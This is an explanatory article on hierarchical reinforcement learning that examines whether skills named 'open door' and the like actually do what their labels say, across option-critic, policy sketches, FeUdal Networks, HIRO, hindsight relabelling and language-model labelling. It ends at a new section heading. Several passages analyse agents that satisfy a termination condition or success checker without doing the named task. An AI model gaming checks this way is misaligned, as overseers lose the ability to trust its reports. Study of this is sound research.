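# Whether named options and skills in hierarchical reinforcement learning do what their labels say

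## What is a named skill, and what would it mean for the name to be true?

Hierarchical reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent makes decisions at two or more levels. The upper level chooses among skills that each last many time steps, and a lower-level policy, the sub-policy, carries out the chosen skill one action at a time. Skills usually have readable names, such as "open door" or "pick up the key". Engineers use these names to follow what the agent is doing, and in some systems the upper level itself picks a skill by its name. But the learning algorithm works from rewards, recorded examples and stopping rules, and does not use the ordinary meaning of "open door", so an agent can score well with a skill whose name is false.

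In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a new state and a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that gives each available action a probability in each state. Training changes the policy to increase the expected sum of future rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Many tasks are divided into episodes, which are separate trials that each end in a terminal state, after which the environment resets.

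A policy of this kind has no unit larger than the single action. If a robot's policy outputs motor commands twenty times a second, opening a door takes a few hundred commands in a row, and nothing in the mathematics marks where the opening begins or ends.

### Options, managers and libraries

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, supplied the missing unit and called it an option. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard formal model of an agent's environment.) An option is a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩:

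- The initiation set I contains the states in which the agent may start the option.
- The policy π gives the probability of each action while the option runs.
- The termination condition β gives, for each state, the probability that the option stops there.

The agent selects the option in a state that belongs to I. It draws an action from π, the environment moves to a new state, and the option stops there with the probability that β assigns to that state. If the option continues, the agent draws another action from π. When the option stops, the agent selects an option again.

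Sutton and colleagues happen to use a door as their illustration. Their option "open-the-door" has a policy for reaching, grasping and turning the knob, a termination condition that recognises that the door has been opened, and an initiation set that restricts the option to states in which a door is present. To make this concrete, take a simulated robot arm on wheels. Let θ be the angle of the door's hinge, with 0° for a shut door, and let d be the distance from the robot to the door. One possible "open door" option is then:

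- I = all states with θ < 60° and d < 1 metre.
- π = a neural network that turns joint angles, gripper position, θ and d into motor commands. After training it usually reaches for the handle, turns it and pulls.
- β = 0 in every state that belongs to I, and 1 in every other state.

With these definitions, β equals 1 when the hinge has passed 60° or when the robot has rolled more than a metre away from a door that is still shut, so stopping doesn't always mean success. Sutton and colleagues describe a similar case, a controller that moves a robot arm to a set position and stops either when the arm gets there or when an unexpected event takes it outside the region where the controller applies. They also allow options that time out, and the end of an episode ends whatever option is running.

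The rule that selects among options is itself a policy, written μ, that assigns probabilities to options rather than actions. Much of the literature calls the upper level a manager and the lower level a worker, terms that come from feudal reinforcement learning. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), an overview of the field, explains that in this approach managers set subgoals, reward workers for reaching them, and use a coarse picture of the state that leaves out the details their workers handle. That picture may show that a door is open but not how the worker opened it.

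A skill library is a collection of skills stored for reuse. Klissarov and colleagues compare it to a software library, where a programmer calls a function without reading its code. They consider it one of the main attractions of hierarchy that a solution to a subtask can be reused without concern for how it works. But a caller who never looks inside a skill has little except its name to indicate what it does.

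### What happens if the option is called G0034

Suppose someone goes through the robot's code and replaces "open door" with "G0034" everywhere. To see what this does to the agent, consider how a manager evaluates an option. If it selects option o in state s and the option runs for τ steps, the reward it can expect along the way is

r(s, o) = E[ R₁ + γR₂ + … + γ^(τ−1) R_τ ],

where R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. The manager also needs the probability that the option will end in each possible state after each possible duration. The environment, π and β fix all of these quantities, and I fixes where the option is available at all. The symbol o does nothing except pick out which triple to use. Klissarov and colleagues make the point formal when they separate an option from its identifier, an element z that uniquely denotes the triple ⟨I, π, β⟩ belonging to it. Change the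 identifier consistently and every probability stays as it was, the manager learns the same values, and the robot opens the same doors. "Close door" would do just as well, and so would "water the plants".

The name G0034 comes from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who recommended this sort of renaming in an April 1976 paper in the *SIGART Newsletter*. There he ridiculed the "wishful mnemonic". Ireson-Paine's short account, which shares the title *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* with McDermott's paper, explains wishful mnemonics as identifiers named after what the programmer would like the program to do, whatever it actually does. Mitchell (2021) quotes the central passage in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. In it, McDermott says that a researcher who calls the main loop of his program "UNDERSTAND" is, until proven innocent, "merely begging the question", and is most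 likely to mislead himself. McDermott advised the researcher to call the loop "G0034" and then see whether he could convince himself or anyone else that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

McDermott's other example of a wishful name was "GOAL". Reinforcement learning has since made "goal" a technical term for a vector with its own reward function and time scale, and "manager" and "worker" are hardly neutral either. Mitchell grants that scientists know these names are shorthand, but she thinks such shorthand misleads the public and can unconsciously shape how experts see their own systems.

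Door opening is easier to check than understanding, because people mostly agree on what an open door is and a sensor can measure a hinge. An engineer can therefore follow McDermott's advice by hiding the name, watching G0034 at work in many situations, and asking what an onlooker would call it. But a modern option is harder to inspect than McDermott's example, because its π is often a neural network. McDermott's researcher could at least read the code of his main loop, while the name may be the only part of a modern option that a person can read.

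Mitchell extends the warning from programs to tests. Researchers name benchmarks after the abilities they hope to measure, as with the General Language Understanding Evaluation, and machines have beaten the human score on such tests without having the general ability named in the title. This happens partly because machines can use shortcuts, statistical regularities in the data that yield correct answers without the skill. A robot benchmark with a task called "open door" could have the same problem, since a score of 90% would measure only what the benchmark's scoring rule counts.

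The renaming argument has a limit that matters for recent systems. Klissarov and colleagues list several kinds of identifier: a plain index, a latent variable (a code generated by the algorithm), a continuous vector, a goal, a program, and a sentence in natural language. With a sentence, one network typically serves many skills and takes the words as part of its input, so the policy becomes π(a | s, z). Replacing "open door" with "G0034" in the input of a finished network may well change what the robot does. Even so, the words act on the network as inputs that were paired with certain movements during training. If the engineers had written "G0034" in every training example from the start, a network with no previous exposure to English would have learned to open the door when given "G0034". A network whose text component has already been trained on large amounts of ordinary writing differs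 because it starts with some associations between words.

Language can also enter at the upper level, when the manager is a language model that picks from a list of skill names. Renaming a good door-opening skill "G0034" will probably stop the manager from choosing it, and renaming it "close door" will make the manager choose it at the wrong moments. If the skill is an ordinary option with its own π, the name affects when it runs but not what it does once it is running. A false name therefore harms this agent's performance, whereas in the purely numerical agent of 1999 it would only have confused people.

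### Label, specification and behaviour

A skill's *label* is its name or description as a person would read it, such as "open door". Its *specification* is whatever training or scoring uses to define the skill. Its *behaviour* is what the sub-policy does to the world when it runs.

In the running example, the specification might be a reward of 1 at the moment θ passes 60°. Klissarov and colleagues call this an option reward and distinguish it from the environment's reward, which might arrive only when the robot delivers a parcel two rooms away. NEXUS, the system in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026), gives each skill its own reward, stated in terms of the objects in the scene, and keeps these rewards separate from the environment's reward so that the skills stay distinct from one another. Specifications can also take other forms, such as demonstrations and hand-written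 code.

There can be two gaps, the first of which is between a skill's label and its specification. "θ passes 60°" is a reasonable test for "the door is open", but it leaves out the handle, the hinges and anyone standing behind the door, and a draught could satisfy it. It also excludes a door at 55°, which may be open enough for the robot to drive through. Klissarov and colleagues give an example with the same gap, a grasping skill that earns reward when the robot holds the object. Somebody has to turn "holds" into a condition on sensor readings, and an object wedged between the gripper and the table might meet that condition.

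The other gap is between specification and behaviour. Training maximises the option reward only approximately, and only in the situations that came up during training. A robot that practised on light interior doors may push too weakly at a fire door and never get the hinge past 10°, even though the specification is sensible.

The two gaps need different remedies. More practice, more data or a larger network can close the gap between specification and behaviour, but will not close the gap between label and specification. These remedies may even make the behaviour match the label less well, because a stronger learner gets better at satisfying the specified condition, including in ways the designer never thought of.

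Options vary in how much of their label appears in their specification. In the 1999 example, all three parts of the triple refer to the door. A door must be present, the policy turns the knob, and the termination condition recognises an open door. Klissarov and colleagues note that research papers often simplify. In many papers, an option can start in any state, and in some, every option stops after a fixed number of steps. If an "open door" option has both simplifications, neither its I nor its β refers to doors. Whether the name is true then depends entirely on π, which gets its behaviour from the training objective.

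### Four things the name could promise

Even with these three things kept apart, "is the name true?" is ambiguous, because people expect at least four different things from a skill called "open door". No skill works every time, so each expectation should be judged by how often it holds.

The most obvious reading of the name concerns the *outcome*, that the door is open when the skill stops. A stricter reading also requires that the skill opened it. The difference matters in the 1999 example, whose initiation set requires only that a door be present, whether open or closed. If the option starts in front of an open door, the agent takes a single action and β ends the option because the door is open, although the robot has opened nothing. This is good enough for a planner that needs a way into the next room, but such runs are not evidence that the robot can open doors.

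A skill's name can also imply a *manner* of acting. Most people who hear that a robot can open doors assume that it uses the handle and leaves the door in working order. A robot that drives into the door at speed still achieves the promised outcome if the hinge passes 60°. Manner is also awkward to specify because, in the basic form of the framework, π and β depend only on the current state, which may not show how the door was opened. Sutton and colleagues also allow semi-Markov options, a more general type whose decisions may depend on everything that has happened since the option began. The termination condition of such an option could distinguish turning the handle from ramming the door, but only if someone wrote that distinction into it.

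*Scope* is the set of states from which the skill should work, which should include every state in I, where the agent offers it. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a door that sticks and needs an unusual push and jiggle, on which a ready-made door-opening skill may fail. This can be fixed by improving π until it handles sticking doors or by shrinking I to exclude them, though in the second case the label would more accurately read "open a door that moves freely". An option that may start anywhere has to work everywhere to fit its label, since the manager can call "open door" even in the middle of a field.

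The initiation set is sometimes learned too. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (2026) cuts recorded observations into segments and turns the recurring segments into options. It learns each π by imitation, and it learns I and β as classifiers from labeled and unlabeled examples. The manager may select an option only where the learned I permits it. The promise of scope can then fail either because the policy is too weak for a state that belongs in I, or because the classifier includes a state where the skill cannot succeed.

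The last promise is *responsiveness*, meaning that a different label would have produced different behaviour. A robot might, for example, have always practised in a room where the only thing of interest was a closed door. Told "open door", it opens the door by the handle, without damage, from any starting point in the room. Told "wipe the table" after someone has brought in a table, it also opens the door. The first three promises hold for "open door", but the robot is reacting to the sight of a closed door, not to the words. Revealing this takes at least one run with the same scene and different words, because the robot would behave correctly however many times it was told "open door".

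Responsiveness is less of a concern for classical options, because each option has its own policy and the manager's choice determines which one runs. Two of those policies may still have learned much the same behaviour. Responsiveness becomes a serious question when a single network serves all the skills and receives the label as an input alongside the camera image, because nothing in that design forces the network to use the label.

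### Where the names come from

A skill's name describes different things depending on when it is given. When a designer writes "open door" above a reward function, the skill has not been learned yet, so the name describes what the designer intends. Annotators who caption recorded demonstrations describe what the person or robot in the recording did, but the policy that later learns from the recording may do something else.

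Language models now supply names as well. In *Skill-Latent Rewards* (2026), a language model is given a description of DoorKey, a small grid world where the agent must fetch a key to get through a locked door, and proposes sequences of subgoals such as "pick up the key", "open the door" and "reach the goal". The method trains an agent on each sequence and keeps the one with the highest average return. This is a sensible way to find a useful hierarchy but a weak check on the names, because a high return shows that the agent reached the goal, not whether it opened the door during the segment named "open the door".

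Other skills are named only once they exist. For software agents that call tools, *CIPO* (2026) collects sequences of tool calls that recur often and builds a readable name for each from the names of its parts. Listing a directory and then reading a file, for example, becomes something like "list-and-read". Such a name accurately identifies which tools run, but it describes what they do only as accurately as the tools' own names do. A language model can also write a description of a finished skill from its code or a record of its runs.

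When an algorithm discovers skills without supervision, a skill often has no name until a researcher watches videos of, say, skill number 7 and decides that it looks like door opening. This is the closest case to McDermott's procedure, because the skill began with an arbitrary label like G0034. But the researcher sees only a sample of the skill's behaviour, and someone who has watched ten clips with a door in them does not know what skill number 7 does in a room without one. Klissarov and colleagues also point out that when an algorithm infers latent codes from behaviour, the inference enforces only that different codes go with distinguishable behaviour, so the behaviour under one code need not match any human concept.

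A planner that chooses skills by name relies on the label when it puts "open door" before "go through", and it will build the same plan whether or not the label is true. A person supervising the agent also relies on the label because, as Klissarov and colleagues observe, people can follow and correct a sequence such as "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor" far more easily than a series of joint forces.

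## What in training ties a sub-policy to its name?

Whether a planner or supervisor can rely on a skill's name depends largely on the training objective. The way to judge a name is to work out how much worse the sub-policy would have scored on that objective if it had done something other than what the name says. If it would have scored just as well, the name is accurate only by luck. Most of the methods below date from before 2019, and newer systems largely recombine them.

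### A designer's reward and stopping rule

The most direct method is for a person to write the subgoal down. Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as the typical way to train options: the designer supplies subgoals, along with "pseudo-rewards" for reaching them. In the door example, let G be the states with the hinge past 60° and r_G the reward of 1 for entering them. The option stops in G, and training searches for the policy that maximises

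E[ r_G(s₁) + γ r_G(s₂) + γ² r_G(s₃) + … ].

A sub-policy that wipes the table instead scores zero, so this objective ties the outcome to the condition that defines G. It does not constrain the manner, except that the discount factor makes faster success score higher. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives after 100 steps of careful handle-turning is worth about 0.37, while one that arrives after 20 steps of driving into the door is worth about 0.82. Scope depends on which starting states came up in training.

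Designers have long had to do this work by hand. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) notes that MAXQ, a popular algorithm of the 1990s, requires the designer to define both the subgoals and the subtasks that lead to them. Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2020) automate part of this work in *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning*. At each step, their agent senses a set of high-level events, such as picking up an object. A logic-learning program uses the sequences of events the agent has seen to build an automaton, a small diagram of stages in which each arrow is labelled with a subgoal, written as a true-or-false formula over those events. Each subgoal becomes a subtask with its own policy. When the automaton misclassifies a sequence the agent encounters, the program builds a new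 automaton.

The algorithm chooses the subgoals here, but they are still readable because every word in a formula comes from the list of events. The names are therefore only as accurate as the event detectors. If the "door open" detector also fires when someone leans a ladder against the sensor, the formula, the reward and the label will all contain the same mistake, and nothing in the training loop can reveal it.

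### Option-critic: one reward for everything

Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, did away with the designer's subgoals. The user specifies how many options there should be and need say nothing else about them. Every part of the agent serves a single objective, the expected discounted return on the task itself:

ρ = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … | s₀, ω₀ ],

where s₀ is the starting state and ω₀ the first option. Training shifts each option's policy towards actions that raise ρ. It adjusts the termination conditions using

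A(s, ω) = Q(s, ω) − V(s).

Q(s, ω) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it continues with option ω, and V(s) is the return it can expect if it chooses an option afresh. If Q is 5 and V is 7, then A = Q − V is −2, and the update raises the probability that ω stops in s. A positive A lowers that probability, so the option runs for longer.

No term in the objective ρ specifies what an individual option is for. Swapping two options everywhere, or renaming them, leaves ρ unchanged, so ρ can't favour an agent whose option 0 goes up over one whose option 1 does.

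In Seaquest, an Atari game in which the player steers a submarine, Bacon and colleagues trained an agent with two options. They found the result easy to interpret because one option specialised in sequences that included the up button and the other in sequences that included the down button. They also ran the method in a grid of four rooms joined by doorways. With both four and eight options, the options tended to stop near the doorways, which agrees with the intuition that doorways make good subgoals. These descriptions fit the runs that the researchers looked at. But "up" is the name of a button, and calling the option "surface for air" would take further evidence. In the four rooms, training penalised an option for stopping away from the doorways only through the effect on the total score.

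Without correction, the method may leave no options to name. Single actions are enough to solve any Markov decision process, and Bacon and colleagues found that the termination update tends to shrink options over time. They countered this by adding 0.01 to A, which favours continuing the current option. Vezhnevets and colleagues describe how such training can degenerate until one option does the whole task or the manager switches options at every step. Another remedy is a "deliberation cost", which *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) explains as a margin by which a new option must beat the current one to replace it. All these corrections make options last longer, but they don't affect what an option does with the extra time.

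Bacon and colleagues object to subgoal methods because each option optimises its own reward and ignores the effect on the overall task. The objection is sound if the aim is a high score, but the isolation helps keep an option's name accurate, because the task reward cannot turn a door-opening option into something that earns more reward. The method remains in use. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), for example, applies it to networks made up of many specialised parts.

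### Policy sketches: names that several tasks share

*Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2016) describes a method that falls between fully specifying each subgoal and specifying none. The learner is given a short sequence of symbols, called a sketch, for each task. In a two-dimensional crafting game modelled on Minecraft, the sketch for making a plank is "get wood, use toolshed", and the sketch for making a stick is "get wood, use workbench". The learner receives no definition of "get wood", no reward for holding wood and no signal that a step is complete. It is rewarded only when it finishes the whole task.

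Each symbol b has its own sub-policy π_b, a small neural network that picks either an ordinary action or a special STOP action. To attempt a task, the agent runs the first sub-policy in the sketch until it picks STOP, then the second, and so on. Training maximises the sum of expected returns over all tasks,

J = Σ_τ E[ return on task τ ].

Because π_b is the same network wherever b appears, its update adds together the gradients from every task whose sketch contains b.

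Training on the plank task alone would give the label "get wood" almost no content. The first sub-policy could fetch the wood, fetch it and also make the plank, or stop immediately and leave everything to the second, all for the same reward. The stick task removes some of this freedom, because if "get wood" went on to the toolshed and made a plank, the workbench sub-policy would have to go back for more wood. "Get wood" appears in eight of the ten crafting sketches, so its sub-policy has to be useful as a first or middle step in the tasks for planks, sticks, bridges, beds, axes, shears, gold and gems, and fetching wood is the obvious candidate.

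Sharing sub-policies across tasks doesn't strictly force each one to do what its name says. Imagine an agent whose "get wood" sub-policy always stops at once. Its toolshed and workbench sub-policies check what the agent is carrying and fetch wood first if it has nothing to work with, and its factory sub-policy does the same if it has only iron. Going by the list of sketches, this agent could complete all ten tasks and earn the same reward. But sharing makes it much easier to learn a "get wood" sub-policy that does get wood, since one network can learn this from eight tasks at once, while the agent imagined here has to learn it separately in three sub-policies.

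Sharing a sub-policy across tasks does less to tie it to its name when its symbol is rare. "Use bridge" occurs only in the sketch for getting gold, so its sub-policy is never trained on another task. It is also the last symbol in that sketch, so the sub-policy has to collect the gold as well as cross the water. The same is true of "use axe" and the gem. Both sub-policies do more than their names suggest.

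Andreas and colleagues held two tasks out of training, making a bed and making an axe, then ran the sub-policies in the order given by the new sketches without further learning. The agent completed 77% of attempts, compared with 89% when it trained on all the tasks. They take this to suggest that the sub-policies had "discovered the behavior suggested by the semantics of the sketch". The bed result supports this, because the bed sketch puts "get grass" after "use toolshed", an order that occurs in no other task. The axe result is weaker evidence, because the four steps for making an axe are exactly the first four steps for getting a gem, a training task, so the agent had already practised them in that order. The perverse agent described above would also pass both tests, since a high completion rate shows only that the sub-policies work together.

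In the same experiment, Andreas and colleagues also trained a single network that received the entire sketch as an input. It completed 49% of attempts at the training tasks and 1% at the held-out ones. This design performed far worse than giving each label its own network.

### FeUdal Networks: a goal as a direction

A manager can also send its worker a vector instead of choosing from a list. In the system of Vezhnevets and colleagues, the manager converts the current image into a learned internal state vector s_t and outputs a goal g_t, a direction in the space of such states. The worker receives the goal and picks actions.

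The simplest way to train this agent would be to treat it as one large network and let the gradients from the worker's actions flow back into the manager. Vezhnevets and colleagues rejected this because it would deprive the goals of "any semantic meaning" and leave them as internal variables of the model. A worker could come to treat a certain vector as the signal to fire a torpedo, and the manager would learn to send it at the right times, with no connection between the vector and any direction of movement. They cut the connection instead. The manager learns separately to output directions in which the state moved when returns were better than expected, and the worker receives an intrinsic reward for moving the state in those directions:

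r_t^I = (1/c) Σ_{i=1..c} cos( s_t − s_{t−i}, g_{t−i} ).

Here s_t − s_{t−i} is the change in state over the last i steps, g_{t−i} is the goal set at the start of those steps, and c is 10. The cosine is 1 when the change and the goal point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The reward is the average of this cosine over the last ten goals. It does not depend on distance, so a tiny movement in the goal's direction gets the same reward as a large one.

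This gives each goal a meaning that doesn't depend on how the worker responds to it. But each goal is a list of 256 numbers in a learned space, and no one can tell from the numbers alone that a goal means "swim up". To find out what the sub-policies did in Seaquest, Vezhnevets and colleagues recorded goals from the manager during play, fed one of them to the worker for a whole episode, and plotted where the submarine went. One goal sent it to the surface, and they describe that sub-policy as swimming up for air, so the readable name came from people watching the behavior, as it did with option-critic.

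To make the worker respond to the manager's goals, the design multiplies the worker's output by a linear transformation of the recent goals. The transformation has no constant term, so it cannot learn to produce a fixed vector that would make the actions independent of the goals. Different goals will generally produce different action probabilities, but a goal can affect the actions without being achieved, and only the intrinsic reward favours achieving it.

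The worker maximises R + αR^I, where R is the return from the environment, R^I is the return from the intrinsic reward, and α is a weight that the experiments drew from between 0 and 1. The worker therefore gains by ignoring the manager's goal if doing so earns enough points in the game. Feudal reinforcement learning, as Dayan and Hinton proposed it in 1993, hid the environment's reward from the lower level. Vezhnevets and colleagues tried that version, and it scored worse than the mixture but better than their other variants, including a network trained end to end without an intrinsic reward. These game scores show that training the manager and worker separately helps an agent play, and that some departure from the manager's goals helps too, but Vezhnevets and colleagues did not measure how often the worker moved in the direction the manager set.

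### HIRO: rewriting the manager's records

HIRO, the method of *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018), also has a manager that sends vectors, but it uses the environment's own state rather than a learned summary. A goal is a desired change in that state. *SHIRO* (2022) gives the worker's reward as

r = −‖ s_t + g_t − s_{t+1} ‖,

the negative distance between the state that the manager wanted and the state that the worker reached. Suppose a robot stands at (0, 0) and the goal is (3, 4). If it moves to (1, 1), it is still (2, 3) short of the target and its reward is about −3.6. Between the manager's decisions, a fixed rule updates the goal to s_t + g_t − s_{t+1}, here (2, 3), so that it keeps pointing at the same place.

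A worker that heads north when the goal lies east loses reward in proportion to how far it ends up from the goal. The worker's reward contains no game score, so nothing offsets that loss. The route affects the reward only through the worker's distance from the goal along the way. Where the state consists of familiar quantities, such as position, a person can read the goal directly.

HIRO trains the manager off-policy, which means that it reuses stored experience from earlier in training. An old record might show that in state s the manager set goal g, and the next few steps earned 10 points. The worker has since changed and might now respond to g differently, so the record is no longer reliable evidence of what setting g earns. HIRO's off-policy correction therefore replaces g in the record with a goal that would lead the current worker to act as the old one did.

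The correction relabels old records with the goal that would now make the worker take the recorded actions, which need not describe where those actions led. Suppose the present worker has a fault and veers east whenever the goal is north. The correction could then label an old record of a journey east as "north". The manager would correctly learn that the goal "north" sends this worker east, even though the label misdescribes the journey. Only the worker's own distance reward trains it to go north when given that goal, and whether it does so fast enough is part of the wider problem of drift when both levels learn together.

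The tests in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* also measured task performance. The correction improved it significantly, although the agent could do quite well without the correction.

### Hindsight: naming a run by where it ended

Hindsight relabelling adds a label after the run, based on what the agent achieved. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) describes an agent that usually fails to reach its goal and so rarely receives a reward. In the simplest version, the agent stores each run twice, once with the original goal and once with m(s_T), the goal that the final state s_T achieves. If the robot was told to put a cup on the shelf but left it on the table, the second copy lists the goal as "cup on the table" and counts as a success. The substitution is legitimate because the goal affects which actions the agent picks but not how the world responds to them.

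Every relabelled run therefore has a label that is true of its outcome, although someone has to supply the function m that defines "achieves". A more serious gap is that the robot's actions may not have caused the outcome. If a draught opens the door while the robot stands idle, the relabelled run presents standing idle as a way to open a door. The same happens if the door was open from the beginning. *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (2025) adapts the method to goals made of logical statements, and its versions cut each run into pieces that satisfy the new goal only in their final state. A run that starts with the door open then can't serve as an example of reaching "door open", but a run in which a draught opens the door still can.

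Hierarchical agents also relabel goals, often to train the manager. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compared forms of relabelling on a task in which a simulated four-legged robot walks through a U-shaped maze. On averages of at least five runs, the agent learned faster with either HIRO's relabelling or hindsight relabelling than with unchanged goals. HIRO's did better than hindsight relabelling, which describes the outcome accurately. One maze is weak evidence, but a designer choosing by success rate alone would have picked HIRO's version, in which a goal may misdescribe where the robot went.

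### Imitation with written labels

Many current robot policies learn from recordings instead of rewards. People steer a robot through a task, someone attaches a sentence ℓ to each recording, and training maximises

Σ log π(a | s, ℓ)

over all recorded moments, where a is the action that the demonstrator took in state s. The policy earns credit for giving high probability to the recorded action.

Imitating demonstrations is the only common training scheme that constrains how a sub-policy does its task. If the demonstrators all turned the handle, a policy that rams the door assigns low probability to their actions and scores badly. But the objective has no separate term for the outcome, so a policy that copies 390 of 400 steps almost perfectly and lets go of the handle during the other ten may score very well without opening the door.

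Training may not make the policy use the instruction either. If the scene always reveals the label ℓ, as in the room with only a closed door, a policy that ignores ℓ can reach the same training loss as any policy that uses it. To make the policy depend on the instruction, the recordings have to include similar scenes with different instructions and different actions.

Labels on recordings also have faults. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* finds skills in recordings without using labels, but still needed some to score its results. A program generated these by detecting changes in the player's inventory and interactions with blocks, and the paper calls them algorithmic annotations, not universal truths. The Minecraft recordings came from an existing game-playing model that wanders and repeats itself. A policy that imitated them would learn the wandering too, under whatever name those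 frames received. The paper also sorts 44 detailed skills into 14 broader categories, which is convenient for scoring. If someone trained on the broad labels, one name would cover several different behaviours and the loss would reward a blend of them.

Robot policies that follow written instructions often run without a manager, so they are not fully hierarchical agents. The argument about the formula also applies to a worker under a manager, because it does not depend on where the instruction comes from. How often a worker ignores its instructions is a separate, empirical question.

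### A language model names the finished skill

In the schemes so far, either training uses the label or a researcher assigns it after watching the result. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to name the skills and stores the named skills in a library for reuse.

The agent has a hand-made list of true-or-false statements about the world. In Office World, a small grid where the agent delivers coffee and mail, the four statements are that the agent has coffee, has mail, has delivered the coffee and has delivered the mail. At first the agent moves at random until one of the statements becomes true or false, and that change defines a new option. For example, if the agent had coffee before the change and had delivered it afterwards, the option can start when the agent has coffee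 and stops when the agent has delivered it. The option's policy then trains on the environment's reward plus a fixed bonus whenever the termination condition is met. This is a version of the designer's subgoal reward in which the agent picks the subgoals from the designer's vocabulary.

The language model receives the two descriptions and a template, act(start, end), with three permitted words for each slot. For the coffee delivery it returns act(coffee, office). If the option's success rate exceeds a threshold, the system stores the policy in the library under that label. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very sparse rewards, the threshold was 95%.

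Yao and colleagues never explicitly define success, but they describe the bonus as a reward for "successful option execution", and the agent receives it exactly when the termination condition holds. A success rate of 95% therefore means that the option reached its own termination condition in 95% of attempts. If the language model had returned act(mail, office) for the same option, the success rate would have been the same and the skill would have entered the library as a mail delivery. The threshold tests whether the option's behaviour meets its specification, but not whether the label matches that specification.

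That second gap is probably small in these experiments, because the model only has to translate a change in a few statements into one of nine possible labels. A wrong label would also do some damage, which might be noticeable. When the agent discovers a new option, it gets a label for it, looks for a stored skill with the same label, and keeps whichever policy is more accurate. False labels would make the library useless, but the agent learned new Office World tasks faster than SORL, the earlier system it builds on. This result indirectly supports the labels as a set but doesn't verify any individual label.

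Two details of the labeling would matter more in a richer environment. In Montezuma's Revenge, the options act3 and act8 both received the label act(RightLadder, MiddleLadder), although the agent carries a key only in act8. Yao and colleagues present this as a sensible abstraction, since the walk is the same either way. If the key did affect the skill, a shared label would hide a difference that the symbolic record had kept. The model is also prompted to match each label's starting point to the previous label's endpoint where the two connect, so a mistake in one label could carry into the next.

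The system handles manner separately. Given the instruction "Do not touch the stone", a language model identifies the forbidden object, a program turns it into a condition on the state, and the agent receives a penalty whenever the condition holds. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent was committing no new violations after 1.5 million samples. A designer can therefore train manner like any other outcome if someone states the restriction and the system can detect violations. But the restriction applies to the agent's behaviour in general and does not become part of any skill's name.

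The table sets each scheme against the four things that a label may promise.

| Training scheme | Outcome | Manner | Scope | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's subgoal reward | Tied to the reward's condition, which may differ from the label | Open, with some pressure towards speed | Starting states that came up in training | Yes, if each option has its own policy |
| Option-critic | Open; only the whole task's return counts | Open | Open; every option may start anywhere | Choosing an option selects its policy, but no label exists until an onlooker adds one |
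| Policy sketches | Indirect, through usefulness in every task with the symbol; weak for rare symbols | Open | Situations that arise in those tasks | Yes, one sub-policy per symbol |
| FeUdal Networks | Direction of change in a learned space, in competition with the game's reward | Open | States and goals that came up in training | Goals affect actions by design; the intrinsic reward favours following them |
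| HIRO | Distance from the requested state | Open, apart from distances along the way | States and goals that came up in training | The worker's reward depends on the goal; the manager's corrected records may not describe the outcome |
| Hindsight relabelling | Tied to the state reached, whatever caused it | Open | Extends to goals reached by accident | The reward depends on the goal |
| Imitation with written labels | Indirect, through copying | Tied to what the demonstrators did | Situations in the recordings | Open wherever the scene gives the label away |
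| Language model names the skill | Tied to the symbolic change; the label itself goes untested | Open, unless a separate penalty covers it | States in which the agent measured success | Each stored skill has its own policy; the label decides which one the agent retrieves |

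## Can a skill meet its termination condition without doing what its name says?

It can, and it can also do what its name says without meeting the condition. A very simple rule is enough to produce both errors. Suppose the "open door" option stops, and the agent records a success, as soon as the hinge angle exceeds 0.3 radians. That is about 17°, a much lower bar than the 60° in the earlier version of the option. All of the following runs pass:

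- The door already stands ajar at 20° when the option begins, so the option ends after a single action.
- The robot turns round in the corridor and its base bumps a door that someone left off the latch.
- The robot shoves the door to 25° and a spring pulls it shut a moment later, after the option has ended.

A stricter rule would exclude some of these runs, but it would also reject runs that most people would accept. Farama Foundation's *Adroit Door*, a simulated task for a robot hand, is complete only when the door touches the stopper at the far end of its swing. A robot that opens the door halfway fails, even though a person could easily walk through. The description in ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.mobile_manipulation.open_cabinet_drawer*, a drawer-opening task, requires the drawer to be at least 90% open and almost motionless, so a drawer that is 80% open fails. But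 the same file sets a constant named min_open_frac to 0.75, so people who read the description and people who read the code could disagree about how far the drawer must open.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) named the two errors in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*. A phantom success is a run that counts as a success although it did not follow the instruction, and a silent failure is a run that counts as a failure although it did. The standard is the judgment of a person who reads the instruction and looks at the scene.

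Song and colleagues studied success checkers, the hand-written rules that determine from a simulator's state whether a task is done. In the benchmarks they examined, an episode ends at the first state that satisfies the checker, so the checker serves as both the termination condition β and the measure of success. Most of the policies tested are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output motor actions. The policies run without a manager, so each episode resembles one run of one named skill. The results show whether a stopping rule fits a skill's name, but not how a mismatch would affect a manager.

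If a skill's termination condition is met before its task is done (a phantom success), the manager could pick its next skill in a state where the last one is unfinished. A silent failure is the opposite error, in which the skill does its task but the condition isn't met. The option then keeps running until it times out, and the manager could learn that a working skill doesn't work.

### Searching for the states that a checker gets wrong

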